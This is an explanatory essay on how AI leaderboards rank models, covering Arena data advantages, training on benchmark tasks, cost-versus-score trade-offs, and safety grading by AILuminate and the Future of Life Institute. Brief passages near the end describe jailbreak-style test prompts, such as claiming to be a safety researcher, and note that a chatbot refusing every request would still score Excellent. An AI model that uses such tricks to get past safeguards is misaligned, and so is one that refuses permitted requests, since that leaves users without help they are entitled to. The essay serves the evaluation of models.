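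LMArena and the paper were mostly counting different things when they appeared to disagree about how much data open models received. LMArena said the paper put open models at 8.8% and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, which add up to 38.6%.

More contests make a model's score more precise but do not raise its expected value. They also give the company more of the prompts that Arena's visitors type, which are useful because some recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

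To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of training data. They tested each copy on MMLU and on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
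| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes models that companies trained in the usual way, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data, because that model could have learned to give answers that the AI judge scores highly. The experiment is good evidence that such data can produce a large gain on closely related prompts, but the gain in human votes could be smaller.

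Arena's practice of retiring models can also affect the ranking. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' prompts change over the years, so a retired model's score reflects old prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models and removed one halfway through, as the tasks were changing, which altered the final order. They designed the simulation to show that this could happen, so it doesn't tell us how often it does.

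### Training on part of a benchmark

A company can raise a model's score on a fixed benchmark more directly by training the model on the benchmark's tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of those tasks a model would have to train on to reach first place, depending on how the benchmark combines its results. The table gives the number for the median model.

| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
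|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% of tasks | 54% of tasks |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The first and last rows differ because a perfect score exceeds the leader's by more in accuracy than in win rate. Suppose the leading model averages 85% accuracy and beats 95% of its rivals. On a typical task, a perfect score is 15 points above the leader in accuracy but only 5 points above it in win rate. A few perfect scores can therefore make up for weak results elsewhere when models are ranked by average accuracy, but it takes many more when they are ranked by win rate.

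The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't affect other tasks. Real training is less effective and can make a model worse at other things, so the table probably understates the difficulty of reaching first place. The table also describes the median model, while the models most likely to compete for first place start much closer to the top. Of only 22 models compared on MMLU, about three (14%) could reach first place by training on five or fewer subjects if ranked by average score, and about one (5%) if ranked by mean win rate.

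On this evidence, mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to manipulate by training, but it is also the one that lets an added model reverse the order of two others. Averaging is easier to manipulate but doesn't have that problem. A publisher has to decide whether dishonest training or a changing list of models is the bigger threat to its table.

### Real improvement or just a better score

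Competition for rank can make models better at what the test measures, which is what a benchmark is for. The Decoder quotes Arena's view that if testing and data help companies fit their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing." But competition can also raise the score without improving the underlying ability. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

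The two can look identical in the table, but they predict different results on further tests.

| Source of the gain | New votes or questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky score | The gain disappears | No gain |
| Answers learned from the test | The gain disappears | No gain |
| Tuning to one test's habits | The gain remains | Little or no gain |
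| Real improvement | The gain remains | A gain there too |

Testing models on new questions can reveal the first two causes. Artificial Analysis publishes some AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. It adjusted the public set so that both sets give consistent results. If a new model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it had probably seen the public ones in training.

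Tuning is harder to detect, because a model that has learned the patterns of one test will keep doing well on fresh questions from it. In the experiment with Arena's data, Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had adapted to Arena without improving more broadly. But MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model can become much better at explaining things without learning new facts. A better check would be to collect prompts from people who don't use Arena, show them the three models' unlabelled answers, and see whether they also prefer the models trained on Arena's data.

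## When a ranking helps someone choose a model

People who choose models seem to rely on rankings less than the publicity around first place suggests. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. They doubted leaderboards, mostly because companies can tune models to a fixed test. Those who did use leaderboards treated them as a rough guide for narrowing the search. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what the models cost.

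Only three of the eight interviewees described using a ranking to filter their options. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so some of their opinions were first reactions to examples the interviewer showed them. These counts support a weaker claim than the "paradox" in the paper's title, which is that all eight distrusted leaderboards and used them anyway.

Eight interviews can show that a habit exists, but not how common it is. Even if the eight were a random sample, finding the habit in seven of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. In fact, Sadeghi and colleagues found the eight, six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, through one Canadian university and personal referrals.

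For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it chosen. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A software developer said they had never seen a company launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

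### Whether usage follows rank

Usage data cover far more people than interviews do. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, with scores on the Intelligence Index, which then ran from 0 to 1. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but models scoring 0.6 or less processed about nine-tenths of the text. The pattern seems to hold in 2026, with 84% of OpenRouter usage outside the state-of-the-art models, according to the investor Tunguz.

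How much people care about the index depends on the work. Models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those used for translation scored 0.32. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the best models are not worth their higher prices. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, similarly suggests that users pay for quality when a task is critical and choose cheap models elsewhere. That explanation fits programming but not every use. In Demirer and colleagues' data, people working on search engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while people with legal questions paid $0.16.

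Habit probably explains some of the gap between rank and usage. Claude 4 Sonnet cost about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did better on benchmarks, yet many developers stayed with the older model. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models differed in ways benchmarks don't measure. But their chart covers only about 20 days after the launch, and some developers may not have switched yet. People do switch over longer periods, since none of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February.

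These figures show which models people chose, but not whether they chose well or whether firms that follow a ranking get better results than firms that don't. OpenRouter warns that its usage rankings do not show which model is best for a task, and a model that writes longer answers will rank higher on them.

### Putting a price on success

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) explains in economic terms why a model's rank may not match its value to users. It treats a leaderboard as a consumer that cares only about rank, so a gain in accuracy is worthless unless it moves a model up a place, and the cost of running the model doesn't matter. A real user benefits from any gain in accuracy, but also has to pay for the model and wait for its answers. The top-ranked model can therefore be useless to someone who can't afford to run it.

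For a single task, we can write the user's side as:

value = p × V − c

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, V is what a success is worth to the user, and c is the cost of the attempt. If one model succeeds more often but costs more, it is the better choice when:

V > (difference in cost) / (difference in success chance)

In Artificial Analysis' October figures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at $6.24, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04. If these scores were percentage chances of success, moving from Sol to Astra would add 2 percentage points and cost another $4.97 per task, which would pay off if a success were worth more than $4.97 / 0.02, or about $249. Moving from Astra to Opus 5.5 would add 1 point and cost another $3.80, which would pay off if a success were worth more than $380.

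| Worth of a success | Sol | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.23 | −$0.54 | −$4.24 |
| $100 | $53.73 | $50.76 | $47.96 |
| $300 | $163.73 | $164.76 | $163.96 |
| $1,000 | $548.73 | $563.76 | $569.96 |

The first-place model is the best choice only in the bottom row. At $10 per success, it would lose money on every task, while the third-place model would make money. At $300, the three models are within about a dollar of each other, so the choice hardly matters.

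The thresholds are much less exact than they look, because Artificial Analysis rounds the scores. The true gap between Sol and Astra could be from 1 to 3 points, which puts the first threshold between $166 and $497. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could be from almost nothing to 2 points, so the second threshold could be as low as $190, or so high that Opus 5.5 would almost never be worth the extra money.

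A larger problem is that index points don't measure a model's chance of success. The index includes converted Elo points and a rate of avoiding guesses, and neither is a share of tasks completed. Demirer and colleagues also warn that a gain from 20 to 21 on the index may not be worth the same as a gain from 60 to 61. The costs are also averages over the index's tasks, and a user's own tasks may be shorter or longer.

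Two users who see the same 3-point gap in the table can have different best choices, depending on how often each model succeeds at their own tasks. If all three models succeed on 95% of a user's tasks, Sol is the best choice whatever a success is worth. If the work is harder, and Sol succeeds 20% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeds 40% of the time, Opus 5.5 is better than Sol once a success is worth $44.

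The result also changes if the user can recognise a failure and try again. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so each success costs c/p. If we still treat index points as chances of success, that is $2.31 for Sol, $10.95 for Astra and $17.31 for Opus 5.5. Every task eventually succeeds, so Sol is the best choice whatever a success is worth. If a person has to check each attempt, c also includes the cost of the check, and Sol remains cheapest until a check costs about $135. These figures assume that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Some models fail the same tasks every time, and retrying those tasks adds cost without producing a success.

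### When one model dominates another

A buyer can skip these calculations when one model dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. If a model succeeds at least as often as the other and costs no more, its p × V − c is at least as high no matter how much a success is worth (V).

When companies release new models, one model often matches or beats another at a lower cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

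Dominance on score and cost can disappear when a third measure is added. Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of Astra on Epoch AI's software engineering score, so a software firm had a reason to consider Fable 5.1 even though it was more expensive. Dominance becomes rarer as a buyer considers more measures. If models' positions on different measures were unrelated, one of any two models would dominate the other half the time on two measures, but only 6% of the time on five. Models' positions on quality measures are usually more closely related than that, which makes dominance more common, but better models also tend to cost more, which makes it rarer.

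A model is on the Pareto frontier for price and performance if no other model is better on one without being worse on the other. The frontier shows the best performance available at each price. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) calls it the AI Economic Frontier and reports that it has been moving steadily towards better models at lower prices. It also counts 453 active text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024. A buyer who cares only about price and performance can ignore every model below the frontier.

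The frontier leaves several models to choose from, but some of them may not be the best choice whatever a success is worth to the buyer. Suppose the unrounded scores of Sol, Astra and Opus 5.5 were 55.4, 56.6 and 58.4. None of the three would dominate another. Astra would be better than Sol only if a success were worth more than $414, but Opus 5.5 would be better than Astra at any value above $211. Buyers would therefore do best with Sol below $292 and with Opus 5.5 above it. Astra could still suit someone with a fixed limit of, say, $7 per task.

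### When the order is good enough to follow

Even when no model dominates, a ranking can be enough if the tested work is close to the user's own. Speech recognition benchmarks, for example, count the words a system gets wrong, which is also what most users care about. In Hardy and colleagues' interviews, a developer of such systems found these benchmarks useful. But another participant, who worked on medical AI, found that scores on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how models did in clinical settings.

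The participants in Sadeghi et al.'s study may have trusted their peers partly because their peers did similar work. A colleague in the same laboratory has often tried the model on nearly the same tasks, which no public benchmark can offer. Colleagues usually haven't tried many models, though, so their advice is better for confirming a choice than for finding a new model.

A ranking can also help a buyer when the lead is too small, relative to the noise, to show which model is better. Suppose that exactly one of the two coding agents that solved 396 and 394 of 500 problems succeeded on 42 of those problems. The 0.4-point lead then has a standard error of 1.3 points, and if we know nothing else about the agents, there is a 38% chance that the second is really better. Even so, a buyer who chooses the first gives up only about a third of a point on average, compared with about three-quarters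 of a point for one who chooses the second. If the agents cost the same, the buyer should take the higher-ranked one.

If the higher-ranked agent costs more, noise matters a great deal, because the buyer may be paying for a lead that doesn't exist. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates scores on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 of its 500 problems at random, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 entries on them, and did this 5,000 times. The top entry in a draw usually scored higher on it than on the full test, and that excess measures the luck in coming first. After adjusting for the length of the full test, they estimated that luck inflated the 79.2% score of the two entries tied for first by 0.9 points.

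To check the method, Xu and colleagues split 14 benchmarks in half, picked winners on one half and scored them again on the other. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A company that paid more for each new leader may often have paid for gains that were due to chance. The scores just below the top are also inflated, by about 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the correction narrows the gaps between the leaders by less than it lowers their scores.

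Following the ranking also makes sense when a wrong choice is cheap to correct. Suppose a firm picks the top-ranked model when another would have been worth $500 a month more, then takes two months to notice and spends $300 to switch. The mistake costs $1,300. If a proper comparison would have cost $6,000, the firm was right not to run one.

Companies don't seem to switch AI providers often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. This suggests that a firm should take more care over choosing a provider than over choosing between two models from the same one, though low switching doesn't prove that switching is hard, since satisfied customers have no reason to leave. On OpenRouter, where changing models takes little work, developers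 moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 almost immediately.

### Making a shortlist

A ranking is often most useful for deciding which models to test. One software developer told Hardy and colleagues that the only way to learn which model works best for a task is to try models on it. Nobody can test hundreds of models, so anyone choosing one has to decide how far down the table to test.

In Xu and colleagues' results, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. We can use these shares as rough chances that each entry is really the best. Suppose a firm has 10,000 tasks a year, each worth $100 if it succeeds, and all the entries cost the same to run. If the best entry succeeds 2 percentage points more often than the one the firm picks, the wrong choice costs the firm 0.02 × 10,000 × $100, or $20,000 a year.

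| Entries tested | Chance of missing the best | Expected loss from missing it | Total if a test costs $2,000 per entry | Total if a test costs $8,000 per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (take a leader) | 69.5% | $13,900 | $13,900 | $13,900 |
| Top 2 | 40.5% | $8,100 | $12,100 | $24,100 |
| Top 3 | 14.1% | $2,820 | $8,820 | $26,820 |

At $2,000 per test, the firm should test the top three entries. Testing another is worthwhile only if its chance of being the best, multiplied by $20,000, is more than $2,000, so the chance must be above 10%. The fourth-place entry came first in fewer than 10% of the draws, so the firm doesn't need to test it. With ten times as many tasks, a 1% chance would be enough, and the firm might want to test most of the 13 entries that Xu and colleagues place in the top tier.

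At $8,000 per test, the firm should take one of the leaders without testing anything. That price is plausible. The example assumes that the firm's test always finds the best entry, but detecting a 2-point difference takes a large test. If two models disagree on about 8% of tasks, the test needs roughly 800 tasks before a 2-point lead exceeds its 95% margin of error. At October's costs per task, running that many would cost about $1,000 for Sol and $8,000 for Opus 5.5, not including the cost of checking the results. A test of 100 tasks would be much cheaper but could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more.

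A small test is therefore worth running mainly when the firm's work is unusual enough for the models to differ widely on it. The ranking is then also a weaker guide to which model is best, so the chances of being best should be spread over more models than in the table above. Xu and colleagues' shares probably spread them somewhat more widely already, because they come from draws of 268 problems, which are noisier than the full 500. They may therefore understate how likely the leaders are to be the best.

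The top few entries are not always the best shortlist. Both tied leaders use Claude 4.5 Opus with different surrounding software, so a firm might do better to replace one of them with an entry that uses another model. This would be in line with the varied portfolios that Moondra and colleagues recommend.

### When first place is a poor guide

Some users have a requirement that matters more than a model's rank. A hospital that must run a model on its own computers can use only open-weight models, and the best one it could download in late October scored 32 on the Intelligence Index. The hospital should remove the models it can't use before comparing the ranks of the rest, and it may find that none of those is good enough.

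Users with minimum requirements are also an exception to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's account, in which users gain from any improvement in accuracy. If a process is only allowed to run with an error rate below 1%, an improvement from 5% to 2% doesn't help, while one from 1.1% to 0.9% lets it run. Such a user's benefits come in steps, as the leaderboard's do, but the user's step is at the required error rate, while the leaderboard's are where one model overtakes another.

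Rare, expensive errors can reverse the order entirely. They add a term to the formula:

value = p × V − c − q × L

Suppose two models process refunds at the same price, and a correct refund is worth $5. Model A gets 97% right and makes a harmful error in 1% of cases. Model B gets 95% right and makes a harmful error in 0.2%. Both pass the remaining cases to a person. A ranking by success rate puts A first, and A's extra successes are worth an average of 10 cents per refund. But A also makes harmful errors in an additional 0.8% of cases, which outweighs that gain if a harmful error costs more than $12.50.

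Ordinary benchmarks are usually too small to measure rare, harmful errors. A model that makes a harmful error on 0.2% of tasks has a 37% chance of making none in 500 tasks. Even after 500 tasks without a harmful error, a model's true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. If each error costs $10,000, that rate would mean an expected loss of $60 per task. Someone facing losses of that size needs a much larger test aimed at those errors, or a person to check the model's work.

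A ranking also gives little information about which models work well together. Suppose a firm gives every task to Sol and passes only the failures to Opus 5.5. If we again treat index points as success chances, Sol fails 45% of the time, so the average cost is $1.27 + 0.45 × $10.04, or $5.79. If Opus 5.5 can solve 20% of the tasks that Sol fails, the combination succeeds on 64% of all tasks. It then succeeds more often and costs less than Opus 5.5 alone, provided the firm can detect Sol's failures at little expense.

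The best model to pair with Sol is the one that solves the most tasks Sol fails for the money, and it may rank well below Opus 5.5. A model that solves 46% of all tasks but 30% of the tasks Sol fails would raise the combined total to 68.5%. Overall scores can't show this, because they don't record which tasks each model solved. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites research in which trying cheaper models first cut costs by up to 98% while matching the best model's quality, though that was the largest saving, not a typical one.

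Choosing one model was still the main decision for most companies in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues found in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service that just over half of companies used a single model in a given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to one model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* argues that large companies now add suppliers instead of replacing them. Both can be true, since a company can pay several suppliers and still send most of its work to one model.

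### Researchers and regulators

Researchers who develop new methods have a better reason than buyers to care about rank, because they want to know whether a method beats earlier ones on a shared test. Hardy and colleagues found that in research a better score was often enough to count as success. One participant said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. For this purpose the test doesn't have to resemble anyone's daily work, but the lead has to be real. A new record on SWE-bench Verified with a lead of half a point doesn't show that the method is better.

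Other researchers use models only as tools, and for them the newest top-ranked model may be the wrong choice. All three language-processing researchers in Sadeghi and colleagues' study felt pressure to compare their work with the top models, but the researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not. One participant said reviewers had asked for larger models than a university could afford to run. In an experiment that compares two ways of writing instructions, an older model that many earlier papers used can be more informative than a new one at the top of a table.

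Regulators usually need to know what a model can do, for example whether it can give substantial help with a cyberattack, and they can't learn that from its position relative to other models. A policy researcher in Hardy and colleagues' study made this distinction and added that a model's absolute risk is much harder to assess than the difference between two models, because people may use a model in ways that a benchmark doesn't cover.

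A ranking can still help a regulator decide where to start. If the regulator can examine only five models closely, the top five on a relevant test of hacking skill are a sensible choice. If the highest-scoring model on that test is clearly below the level of concern, the models ranked under it are too, at least in the configurations tested. Neither step works with a general index, because a model can rank low overall and still be very good at the skill the regulator is worried about.

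## Ways of presenting comparisons that keep more information

A buyer with a budget, a hospital with a minimum requirement and a lawyer who does one kind of work all need information that a rank leaves out. Several publishers show it. Their designs leave part of the decision to the reader, who then has more to read and more chances to make a mistake.

### Score against cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for plotting accuracy against cost. The paper reports five runs of each coding agent on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and draws a line through the best trade-offs. A user can reach any point on the line between two agents by sending some tasks to one and the rest to the other. In the earlier example, Sol scored 55.4, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.4. Sending 43% of tasks to Sol and the rest to Opus 5.5 would cost an average of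 $6.24 per task, the same as Astra, but would score 57.1.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025) uses this format for a set of agent benchmarks. Each row shows the accuracy and cost of a model with its surrounding software, and whether that combination is on the Pareto frontier. HAL also publishes a grid of which agents solved which tasks, so a firm can see which agents would work well together.

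The plot lets readers decide how much a success is worth, but it looks more exact than it is. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) analysed 58,197 records from HAL. Across seven benchmarks, the frontiers had 35 steps from one agent to a more accurate and more expensive one. In 27 of these steps, the data could not show that the more expensive agent was more accurate. HAL's tables probably make this problem worse, because they show the accuracy of each combination's best run. Reported costs also differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7, which is enough to put the wrong agents on the frontier.

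### Weights set by the reader

Dynaboard, a platform that Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues described in 2021, let readers set weights for accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and re-sorted the models accordingly. To put these measures on one scale, it estimated how much accuracy the models on the board typically lost for a gain in, say, speed. This estimate is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows what a second saved is worth. But it depends on which models are in the table, so adding a model could reverse the order of two others, as it can with mean win rate. Artificial Analysis has a model recommender that also starts from the user's priorities.

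The result is still a single order, but the reader sets the weights, not the publisher. This works well for people who know what weights they want, but most people can't say whether physics deserves 10% or 20%. A sales team can also move the sliders until its own model wins. A site could help by showing how far the weights can move before first place changes, which Huang's sign-flip radius measures.

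### Separate tables, and a record behind each row

A publisher can also decline to combine the tests. ARC Prize, which publishes a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI, lists models by date, with a column for each benchmark and no overall rank. These are four of its rows from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
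| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

On the first benchmark, all four models are within four points of each other. On the third, two get almost everything right and the other two get almost everything wrong. Averaging the three benchmarks would give the lower two about 60% each, although neither scored close to 60% on any of them.

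The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, has a separate table for each of 17 benchmarks and a report on each of 78 models. Someone worried about models helping with chemical weapons can open the table on that risk, and someone about to buy a particular model can open its report. Epoch AI likewise keeps results from many benchmarks in one searchable place, alongside its single capability score. Readers still have to know which table matters, and a narrow table may be based on few tasks or votes.

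Another approach keeps the ranking but attaches a record to every row. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* gives an example of why this matters. In February 2025, the AI company Hugging Face rescored 3,751 entries on its Open LLM Leaderboard because the scoring program had rejected correct maths answers written in an unexpected format. The models and questions stayed the same, but the average score on the maths test rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

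The essay proposes recording at least the exact version and settings, the prompts and tools, the scorer, the uncertainty, the cost, and what the test does not measure. Eval Factsheets, a 2025 proposal, offers a standard questionnaire for documenting evaluations in this way. MLCommons already requires developers to supply system details, code and logs for its benchmarks, depending on the category they enter.

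Even a short record of how a test was run can settle an argument about a ranking. Artificial Analysis lists the number of tasks and repeats for each test in its index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and each model tries each task three times, which makes 198 attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead of 67.2% to 65.2% over Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore 133 successes against 129. A reader who knows this is unlikely to pay much more for the higher-ranked model. But a record takes work to write, few people will read it, and even a careful one doesn't help if the test is irrelevant to the reader's decision.

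### How AILuminate computes a grade

Unlike these designs, which all compare models with one another, a grade compares each model with a standard, so it can indicate whether a model is acceptable. The most developed example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the method. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, defamation, privacy, and unqualified medical or legal advice. For each hazard, the official test has 1,000 confidential prompts. Some imitate a person who asks for something harmful outright, and others a person who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI judges marks each response as violating the standard or not.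 The score S is the share of violating responses:

S = violating responses / all responses × 100%

MLCommons then divides this by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref

The reference score, S_ref, is the worse of the scores of the two safest "accessible" models, meaning open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last two columns below show what the rules mean for a reference with 2% violating responses and a later one with 1%.

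| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* is 0.5 or less | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | S* is from 1.5 to 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

The same rules produce a grade for each hazard, using the reference's score on that hazard. These grades are noisier than the overall grade. If a system's true rate is 2%, the 95% margin of error from sampling prompts is about 0.25 points on all 12,000 prompts but 0.9 points on the 1,000 for one hazard, which is wide enough to cover nearly the whole Good band.

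### Whether a grade can say that a system is acceptable

Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A rank isn't enough to decide these, because some system always comes first, even if all of them are dangerous. MLCommons' table of English results, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists four systems as Very Good, eight as Good, two as Fair and one as Poor. A buyer who requires at least Good can choose among twelve systems by price.

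The grade also discards information. A system with 0.51 times the reference's violations and one with 1.49 times are both graded Good, although the second produces almost three times as many violating responses as the first. A system with 0.49 times the reference's violations would be graded one level higher than the first, even though the difference between them is too small to matter.

A bigger difficulty is that the standard comes from current models. The reference is the worse of the two best accessible models, so at least two accessible models would always get Good or better, even if every model readily explained how to make nerve gas. A Good grade therefore means "about as safe as the safest small open models", and a buyer has to decide separately whether that is safe enough. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, and no system in the English table reaches it.

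The reference also changes over time. If its rate of violating responses falls from 2% to 1%, a system with a rate of 2.5% drops from Good to Fair without having changed. One better small model can lower many grades at once, though it can't reverse the order of two systems, because their rates are all divided by the same number. MLCommons wants the reference to change so that expectations rise as the technology improves. But this makes a "Good" on its own as hard to compare across years as Intelligence Index scores from different versions. A regulator who needs a stable legal limit would do better to set it on the violation rate itself.

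### What happens when the judges are wrong

According to Ghosh and colleagues, errors by the AI judges are the largest source of uncertainty they observed. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they flag many safe responses by mistake. Suppose a system's true violation rate is t, the judges miss a share a of its violations, and they wrongly flag a share b of its safe responses. Then:

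measured rate = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. For missed violations, this is exactly right. If b is zero, both rates shrink by the same proportion and S* doesn't change. False alarms are different, because they add almost the same amount to every system and pull all the ratios towards 1. Here is what happens if the judges miss 10% of violations, wrongly flag 2% of safe responses, and the reference's true rate is 1%:

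| True rate | Grade with perfect judges | Measured rate | Measured S* | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.00% | 0.69 | Good |
| 0.25% | Very Good | 2.22% | 0.77 | Good |
| 1% | Good | 2.88% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 3.76% | 1.31 | Good |
| 4% | Poor | 5.52% | 1.92 | Fair |

A perfect system and one with twice the reference's violations would get the same grade. The real errors can't have been this damaging, at least in English, because the systems there received four different grades. But even a perfect system can't be graded Excellent if the false-alarm rate is above 0.1%. The cancellation also depends on the judges making the same errors on every system, and they may misread one system's style more often than another's. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span several grades.

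The size of the errors is less clear. For an early version of a sister benchmark, which tests resistance to deliberate attacks, MLCommons reported that the judge passed 17.1% of violating responses and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. It described these rates as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues) reported that AI judges still tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

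### What an AILuminate grade covers

A grade, like any score, applies to a specific configuration. Mistral Large is graded Fair on its own and Good with a filter that moderates its output. MLCommons' rules forbid a company from advertising a grade for a system whose prompts, weights or safety features differ from those tested, and a company that does so may be permanently banned. The grade also depends on the language. In English, Gemma 2 9b is Very Good and Mistral Large with its filter is Good, while in MLCommons' French table Gemma is Good and Mistral Large with its filter is Very Good. Three other systems are missing from the French table because their developers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results, so a missing grade can also be informative.

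The test uses single prompts from people with little skill at getting around safeguards. When MLCommons applied deliberate attacks to 39 models, 35 received lower grades. MLCommons warns that good performance means only that it found no critical weakness.

AILuminate also doesn't penalize unhelpfulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would be rated Excellent. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December that addresses this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same subjects. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. The index measures judgment better than a violation rate alone, but it provides only a score and a ranking, with no line between acceptable and unacceptable.

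A grading scheme also needs updating. The English table covers models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its grades are of little use to someone choosing among the models of December 2026, although they can still learn from how the table works.

### A report card for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has experts grade companies instead of scoring models with a formula. The fourth edition of its report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future systems. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, based on descriptions of absolute performance. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged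 the area grades.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
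| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Existential safety here means being prepared for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. A ranking in this area would put Anthropic and OpenAI joint first. The grades also show that the experts thought both were doing badly.

Small differences can also decide these grades. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the C in the institute's table fits its scale, although its text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. If four experts graded an area, the overall grade would have changed if one of them had given OpenAI a B- there instead of a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

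The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area. The institute wanted them to stress what they thought most critical, and it acknowledges that this can make the results less consistent. An outsider can recalculate the Intelligence Index with different weights but can't do the same here.

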